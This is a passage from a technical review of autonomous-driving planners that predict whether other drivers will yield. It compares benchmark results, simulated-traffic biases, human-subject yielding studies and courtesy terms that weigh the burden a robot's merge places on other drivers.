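A planner can also use a simpler forecast from the start, as a check on the interactive one. BIBeR-CV, the filtered version of BIBeR, first screens the candidate plans against constant-velocity forecasts, in which nobody reacts to the robot, and then runs the game on 28 plans instead of 128. Distelzweig and colleagues ran a related comparison, replacing INTERACT's plan-conditioned forecasts with unconditioned or constant-velocity ones. The table gives overall scores out of 100. The surrounding cars follow the intelligent driver model (IDM) except in the last column, where the learned network SMART drives them.

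| Planner | Test14-hard | Lane changes | Lane changes, learned traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPDM, constant velocity only | 80.75 | 84.07 | 63.40 |
| BIBeR | 79.57 | 81.17 | 70.03 |
| BIBeR-CV | 83.00 | 84.53 | 66.04 |
| INTERACT, conditioned | 85.35 | 89.07 | – |
| INTERACT, unconditioned | 85.49 | 84.71 | – |
| INTERACT, constant velocity | 84.11 | 85.28 | – |

Filtering raised BIBeR's score by more than 3 points in both IDM tests, but the detailed scores don't support the explanation that it removed over-optimistic plans. In the IDM lane changes, none of the six planners caused a collision, and BIBeR had perfect time-to-collision compliance with and without the filter. On Test14-hard, the filter improved the collision score from 97.43 to 98.71 but lowered time-to-collision compliance from 90.81 to 89.71. The biggest change was in progress, which rose from 73.50 to 77.96, whereas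 removing over-optimistic plans should have slowed the planner.

*Driving is a Game* gives a different reason for the filter. At a tenth of a second, a constant-velocity forecast is more accurate than LAformer for IDM cars, so the filter partly compensates for unrealistic traffic. SPDM, which uses only constant-velocity forecasts, scored within half a point of BIBeR-CV on lane changes.

The ranking changed with learned traffic. Unfiltered BIBeR kept the required time margin in 26 of the 30 lane-change scenarios, compared with 20 for both SPDM and BIBeR-CV. Unfiltered BIBeR had one collision, SPDM had two and BIBeR-CV had three. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a constant-velocity forecast is not necessarily the cautious choice. It can be over-optimistic because it doesn't account for drivers who speed up to close a gap.

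INTERACT needs conditioning mainly to make progress in lane changes. Dropping it lowered the lane-change score by 4.36 points but raised the Test14-hard score by only 0.14. The collision and time-to-collision scores for lane changes stayed the same, so conditioning helped the car merge without any measured loss of safety. But IDM cars always brake for a car in front of them, so this test can hardly expose a predictor that overestimates how often people yield. A more direct test would count how often people yielded when the planner chose a plan because it expected them to.

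### Perfect forecasts in existing planners

Correcting optimistic forecasts may not improve a robot's plans. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig and colleagues gave several planners the motion the surrounding cars would actually follow in simulation. DTPP, which normally conditions its forecasts on a tree of candidate plans, did worse with these perfect forecasts. Its reactive score fell from 68.23 to 64.04 on Val14, a set of mostly routine nuPlan scenes, and from 37.27 to 25.12 on interPlan. Three other learned planners changed by less than 1.5 points on Val14 and lost points on interPlan. Removing forecasts lowered every planner's score, so the planners did use them.

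With perfect forecasts, DTPP scored lower overall on interPlan but had significantly fewer collisions and better time-to-collision compliance. This would be expected if its own forecasts had been too favorable and the correct ones made it drive more cautiously. The overall score may also have dropped because DTPP learned to rate plans using its own imperfect forecasts, so its ratings may not suit correct ones.

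More varied candidate plans helped much more than perfect forecasts. Even with an accurate forecast, a planner can't choose a merge that isn't among its candidates. Giving the lane-following planner PDM-Closed 60 plans instead of 15 raised its interPlan score by only about one point, to 42.96. SPDM, which adds lane changes, scored 63.66 with 60 plans while still assuming that everyone else would keep a constant velocity.

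In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers replaced wrong forecasts inside driving models with correct ones, and the models usually changed their route or speed to produce safe plans. In near-collisions, however, the models had focused on the dangerous vehicle too late, so corrections need to be early as well as accurate.

### Retraining on the errors that mattered

Many forecast errors have no effect on the plan. It makes no difference to a robot if it wrongly forecasts a lane change by a car far away. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, look for the errors that did matter by asking after each drive what the robot should have done. If h is how people really moved, r̂ the plan the robot carried out and R(r, h) the reward for plan r, the regret is

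max over r of P(r | h) − P(r̂ | h), where P(r | h) = exp R(r, h) / Σ exp R(r′, h),

with the sum over all candidate plans r′. Using probabilities makes different scenes comparable. In one scene, the robot wrongly forecast that a stopped truck would pull away, and it crashed. In another, it merely swerved too hard at an intersection. The plain difference in reward was almost the same for both, 11.4 and 11.7, but the regret was 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

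The researchers tested the method on 96 simulated driving scenarios with a plan-conditioned predictor. Only 35% of the scenes with the largest average forecast errors were also among those with the highest regret. They then retrained the predictor on different sets of scenes and measured the collision cost in three high-regret scenes they had held back.

| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost |
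| --- | --- |
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 available | 1.2 |

Retraining on the 20 scenes with the highest regret cut collision cost by 65% in three test scenes, about twice as much as retraining on 20 random scenes. Using all the data worked better still, so selecting scenes by regret is most useful when retraining on everything would be impractical. Three test scenes are very few, although the result held on average over three training runs. Collision cost stayed about the same in the 17 low-regret test scenes.

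The calculation is less reliable for a plan-conditioned predictor because it keeps people's motion fixed while varying the robot's plan. Suppose the robot waits and the driver behind holds speed. With the driver's speed fixed, merging would have caused a crash, so waiting has no regret, even if the driver would have yielded. The method therefore misses some excessive caution. It also misses some excessive optimism. If the robot cuts in and the driver has to brake hard to avoid a crash, the calculation treats the braking as given, so cutting in looks like the right choice and the scene has little or no regret.

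## Whether people would really give way, and what it costs them

A robot car pulls into a gap because its model predicts that the driver behind will brake. If the driver doesn't brake, the prediction was wrong, and better data or a better network can correct it. But if the driver has to brake hard, the merge was inconsiderate even though the prediction was right. Better predictions don't fix this, because a planner that counts only the robot's own penalties gives no weight to how hard the driver has to brake.

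### What simulated traffic can hide

In replayed traffic, a merge that needs somebody to brake ends in a crash, even if a person would have braked. But replay can also make merging look too easy. If the logged driver merged and the car behind braked to make room, the recording includes that braking. A robot that merges at about the same moment finds the gap already open, even if it cuts in far more abruptly than the logged driver did.

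IDM cars yield too readily in lane changes, where they always brake, but they sometimes yield too little at junctions. In one example from Peng and colleagues, an IDM car coming from the right drives through a junction as if the test car weren't there.

nuPlan-R, a version of the nuPlan benchmark, uses distance, relative speed and heading to select the cars most likely to interact with the test car. A diffusion model drives those cars, and the rest replay their recorded movements. This change in traffic altered the planners' ranking on Test14-hard, the set of difficult nuPlan scenes.

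| What drives the test car | Score in IDM traffic | Score in learned traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recorded human trajectory | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF (imitates human driving) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion-Planner (imitates human driving) | 68.83 | 75.70 |

PDM-Closed beat the recorded human by 6 points in IDM traffic but trailed by more than 18 in learned traffic. So a good score in IDM traffic can partly reflect how well a planner suits IDM cars. These are overall scores, though, so we can't tell from them how many of the points depended on others yielding.

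Survivorship bias in traffic recordings may make simulated drivers trained on them give way too readily. If the planner's predictor learned from the same recordings, it could make the same mistake, and a closed-loop test with those drivers would appear to confirm the mistaken forecast.

Many nuPlan scenes can't show whether a planner relies too much on people giving way, however the other traffic is simulated. *CaRL* (2025) reports that PDM-Closed scores above 92 both when the other cars replay their recordings and when they react. If reactions barely affect the score, few plans in these scenes depend on people giving way. A better test needs contested scenes, such as the on-ramp merges in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, and some drivers who refuse to give way.

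### Training a planner among obliging cars

If engineers also use obliging cars to train a planner, it learns to rely on other cars giving way. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Waymax*, a driving simulator from Waymo, using reinforcement learning. Their planner lost a point whenever it hit something or left the road, and learned by trial and error to avoid those losses. One version trained among IDM cars, which followed their recorded paths but adjusted their speed to avoid collisions, and another trained among replayed cars. The researchers then tested both versions in both kinds of traffic.

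| Traffic in training | Traffic in the test | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replayed | Replayed | 8.67% |
| Replayed | IDM | 4.91% |
| IDM | Replayed | 25.15% |
| IDM | IDM | 6.50% |

The planner trained among IDM cars collided almost four times as often when the other cars didn't react to it. Fu and colleagues believe that it exploited the "easier" IDM cars, which stopped for it, so training did little to teach it to avoid collisions itself.

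Some of those crashes are artificial, because a real driver would have braked where a replayed car could not. It is fairer to compare the two planners in the same replayed traffic, where the one trained among IDM cars still collided about three times as often as the other. It also collided more often in IDM traffic, the kind it had trained in. The other planner travelled farther along its route in both tests, so it didn't avoid collisions just by holding back.

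This planner doesn't explicitly predict anyone's motion, but it has learned that pulling out in front of people rarely has bad consequences. An engineer tuning a planner by hand can build in the same assumption by lowering the penalty for short gaps step by step and keeping each change that raises the score in IDM traffic. The cars in that traffic always brake, so short gaps barely lower the score, and the final penalty will be too low for drivers who sometimes refuse to brake.

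### Drivers who learn what the robot does

Simulated drivers behave as somebody programmed or trained them to, so evidence about yielding has to come from people. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that deliberately uses people's reactions. It chooses the plan

r* = argmax over r of R_robot( r, h*(r) ), where h*(r) = argmax over h of R_human( r, h ).

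The planner assumes that the person will respond to plan r with the actions that maximize their own reward, R_human. Sadigh and colleagues learned this reward from human driving, assuming that people are exponentially more likely to choose actions with higher reward. The optimization produced some recognizable maneuvers that nobody had programmed. The robot merged in front of a person to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first.

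In the user study, real people drove the other car, and the researchers concluded that the robot could change their behavior as planned. A longer version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), found that such a robot was also more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles. Both results concern whether people's behavior shifted in the intended direction, but a planner that risks a collision must also account for how often people don't respond as intended.

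It also matters how many times people have met the robot. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* tested a planner of the same kind on 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each had 36 encounters with the robot car, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The robot's reward was

−(the human's speed) − 10 × (1 if there is a collision),

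so it gained by slowing people down. The participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Those online watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass.

At first, people often yielded to the robot. By the last encounter, the online participants passed it significantly more often on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout, they had rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had priority. The simulator participants made significantly more progress by the end in all three settings. They had practised without the robot until they reached expert scores, so they probably improved because they got used to the robot, not the controls.

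So a forecast of yielding that was accurate at the first encounter was too optimistic by the twelfth. The effect may be weaker on real roads. This robot tried to slow people down, which gave them a reason to resist, and they risked only points by resisting. But a fleet of identical cars in one city would meet the same drivers repeatedly, and those drivers could learn how the cars behave.

Some drivers may have already learned to cut in closer ahead of autonomous cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in ahead of a nearby human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of the others. The difference remained among cases with similar speeds, at 7.51 metres against 9.25.

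Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car they know will give way, or they may have learned, without thinking about it, that its braking is reliable. They cite a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated vehicle. The researchers who ran it attributed this to drivers exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving.

Other explanations are possible. Waymo's cars leave more room ahead of them, which changes the gaps available to other drivers. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%), which doesn't fit the idea that drivers simply bully it. By the paper's definition of the speed difference, the car cutting in was also typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was usually growing. The study also measured only how people take space from a robot, and didn't test whether they make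 room for one. Still, a driver who expects a robot to back down has less reason to yield to it, and a predictor trained only on how people treat one another would miss this.

### A car that never yields

The most direct way to measure yielding at a junction is to make the robot go regardless of what the human does. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analyzed a virtual-reality experiment that did this. Fifty licensed drivers from New York City, using a steering wheel and pedals, met a robot car at a four-way junction with yield signs. The robot matched their speed on the approach so that both cars arrived at about the same time. One version of the robot never yielded, another always did, and a third decided when to go using a network trained on encounters between human drivers. The table counts the trials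 in which the human crossed first.

| Robot car | Human had right of way | Robot had right of way | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never yields | 4 of 74 | 3 of 71 | 3 of 50 |
| Imitates human drivers | 52 of 75 | 34 of 75 | 30 of 50 |
| Always yields | 61 of 75 | 54 of 75 | 36 of 49 |

The car that never yielded crossed first in 185 of 195 trials (95%). Because it went regardless of what the human did, this figure estimates the interventional distribution, p(h | do(r)), at this junction. The imitating car's crossings would not provide such an estimate, because that car watched the human to decide when to go, as a logged driver does. The trials in which it went first are therefore disproportionately those in which the human held back.

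With the penalties from the merging example, a 95% rate of giving way is too low to rely on. If each of the 10 refusals had meant a collision, going would have had an average penalty of 0.949 × 1 + 0.051 × 100 = 6.1, compared with 5 for waiting. But 195 trials are too few to settle which choice is better. They are compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 3% to 9%, and waiting becomes the better choice above about 4%. The uncertainty is wider than that range because the same 50 people produced all the trials. People may also take more chances in virtual reality, where nobody gets hurt, or fewer on a real road once they recognize a car that never stops.

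The robot's style also affected how people drove. Broaddus and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the human's acceleration from both cars' positions over three seconds, after a reaction delay of half a second. In one layout where the human had right of way but the robot entered first, people braked for the cars that sometimes or always yielded but accelerated with the car that never yielded, apparently expecting it to clear the junction quickly. A predictor trained on people's responses to a hesitant robot could therefore mispredict their responses to a bolder one.

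When the human had right of way, the car that never yielded still crossed first in 70 of 74 trials. A planner that predicted people would give way like this would be almost perfectly accurate, but it would take their turn nearly every time.

### Penalizing influence

A planner could try to leave people alone by paying a penalty whenever its plan changes what they are likely to do. Tolstaya and colleagues provide a measure of that change, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the forecast made with the plan and the forecast made without it:

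D(r) = Σₕ p(h | r) × ln[ p(h | r) / p(h) ].

D is zero if the plan makes no difference to the forecast, and grows as the two forecasts differ more. Averaging D over the robot's possible plans gives the mutual information between the two cars' futures, which the researchers call the interactivity score. They used it to search recordings for interactive scenes and to decide which cars to forecast in detail. They forecast the self-driving car's path better from the cars with the highest scores than from the same number of nearest cars, as long as they used no more than four.

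As a penalty, the score would treat help and harm alike. Suppose a driver has a 20% chance of braking if the forecast ignores the robot's plan, and a 90% chance if the robot cuts in. Then

D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.15.

Suppose a driver waiting in a side street has a 20% chance of getting out, which rises to 90% if the robot slows to let them in. D is again 1.15. A planner penalized for influencing people would have as much reason to avoid letting the driver in as to avoid imposing on someone. Tolstaya and colleagues don't propose such a penalty. For cooperative tasks, they suggest that a learning program could instead earn a reward for influencing others.

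The score can also show influence that doesn't exist, because it comes from observational forecasts. In the junction example, the misleading rise from 30% to 89% gives entering a D of 0.75, although entering doesn't actually affect whether the human slows. Tolstaya and colleagues show a real case in which their measures picked out two cars slowing side by side because of a traffic light, not because of each other.

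*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* uses a narrower definition of influence, in which a robot influences people only if it changes their behavior in a way that raises the robot's own reward. The researchers built a planner that expects people to adapt, and found that it maintained its influence better than earlier methods did across more than 25 encounters. This corrects predictions that become inaccurate as people adapt, but it doesn't protect the driver, because the definition ignores what the driver loses by giving way unless the robot's reward includes it.

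### The courtesy term

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, put the other driver's cost into the objective directly. They had noticed that as planners got better at modeling interaction, cars went from too timid to too aggressive, cutting people off and inching into junctions to go first. Their robot minimizes

C_self(r, h) + λ × max{ 0, C_human(r, h) − C_alt }.

C_self covers the robot's safety, speed and comfort. C_human is the cost to the other driver under plan r, and C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had under a less demanding plan. The weight λ sets how much the difference between C_human and C_alt counts in the robot's planning.

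Subtracting C_alt penalizes the robot only for inconvenience it causes, not for a queue that would have slowed the driver anyway. Because of the "max", the robot gets no reward for making the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

For example, suppose a driver has to slow for a queue ahead whatever the robot does, at a cost of 2. The robot can merge into a tight gap, merge with more room, or wait.

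| Plan | Robot's cost | Driver's cost | Courtesy term | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tight merge | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Roomier merge | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Wait | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A selfish robot takes the tight gap, a moderately courteous one leaves more room, and a very courteous one waits. In the simulations, the robot left a larger gap in front of the human as λ rose, until the human no longer had to brake. When the human started slightly faster, the courteous robot merged behind the human. In a left turn across the human's path, the courteous robot waited in the middle of the junction, while the selfish one turned at once and forced the human to brake.

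The result depends on what the robot would otherwise have done, and the paper covers three alternatives: the robot isn't on the road, it does everything it can to help the human, or it carries on as before. Often all three give the same C_alt. They differ when the human wants to turn right into the path of a robot that is driving straight ahead, so in that case the engineer's choice of alternative also decides who has priority. If the alternative is an absent or helpful robot, the human could have turned immediately, so the robot slows down to avoid the penalty for inconveniencing them. If the alternative is a robot that carries on, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the robot goes first because doing so adds no inconvenience.

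Human drivers also seem to weigh courtesy. Sun and colleagues used 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway to learn the weights of two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without. On another 53 lane changes, the version with the term planned paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the car behind.

But the robot was courteous to only one person at a time. In one simulation, it backed up to block the car behind it so that the favored driver could pass undisturbed. The researchers admit that this may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to everyone at once is harder.

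### When the forecast understates the burden

The courtesy term depends on a forecast of how the driver will respond. Sun and colleagues assume that the driver responds to the robot's whole plan with the action that has the lowest cost for the driver. Any other response would have an equal or higher cost, so if C_human and C_alt are right, the calculated burden is the smallest that the plan could impose. A driver who notices the robot late or brakes harder than necessary bears a larger burden than the calculated one.

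Suppose the driver behind is 12.5 metres away and approaching 5 m/s faster than the merging robot. To avoid hitting it, the driver has to lose that 5 m/s within the gap, which requires a deceleration equal to the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap. If the driver starts braking as soon as the robot moves over, this is 25 / 25 = 1 m/s². If the driver starts 1.5 seconds later, only 5 metres remain, and the required deceleration is 25 / 10 = 2.5 m/s².

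Suppose the driver's cost is the square of the deceleration, and zero if the robot waits. The cost is then 1 if the driver brakes at once and 6.25 if the driver brakes late. Let λ be 1, and let the robot's own cost be 1 for merging and 5 for waiting. A planner that forecasts immediate braking calculates a total of 2 for merging, so it merges. If the driver in fact brakes late, the total is 7.25, and the robot should have waited. In the simulation by Tang's group, the conditional forecast made this mistake about when the human would brake.

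A leaking forecast can hide more of the burden. If it treats the robot's entry as evidence that the human has already slowed, it predicts that the human needs no further braking, and the courtesy term is close to zero. The same error makes the plan look both safe and courteous, so a planner that searches many plans is more likely to choose it. Raising λ can't help, because λ multiplies a burden that the forecast has left out.

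The robot can, however, measure much of the burden afterwards. Its sensors record how hard the driver behind braked after each merge, and engineers can compare this with the planner's forecast. If drivers regularly brake harder than forecast, the planner has been underestimating the burden its merges put on them, even if none ended in a crash.
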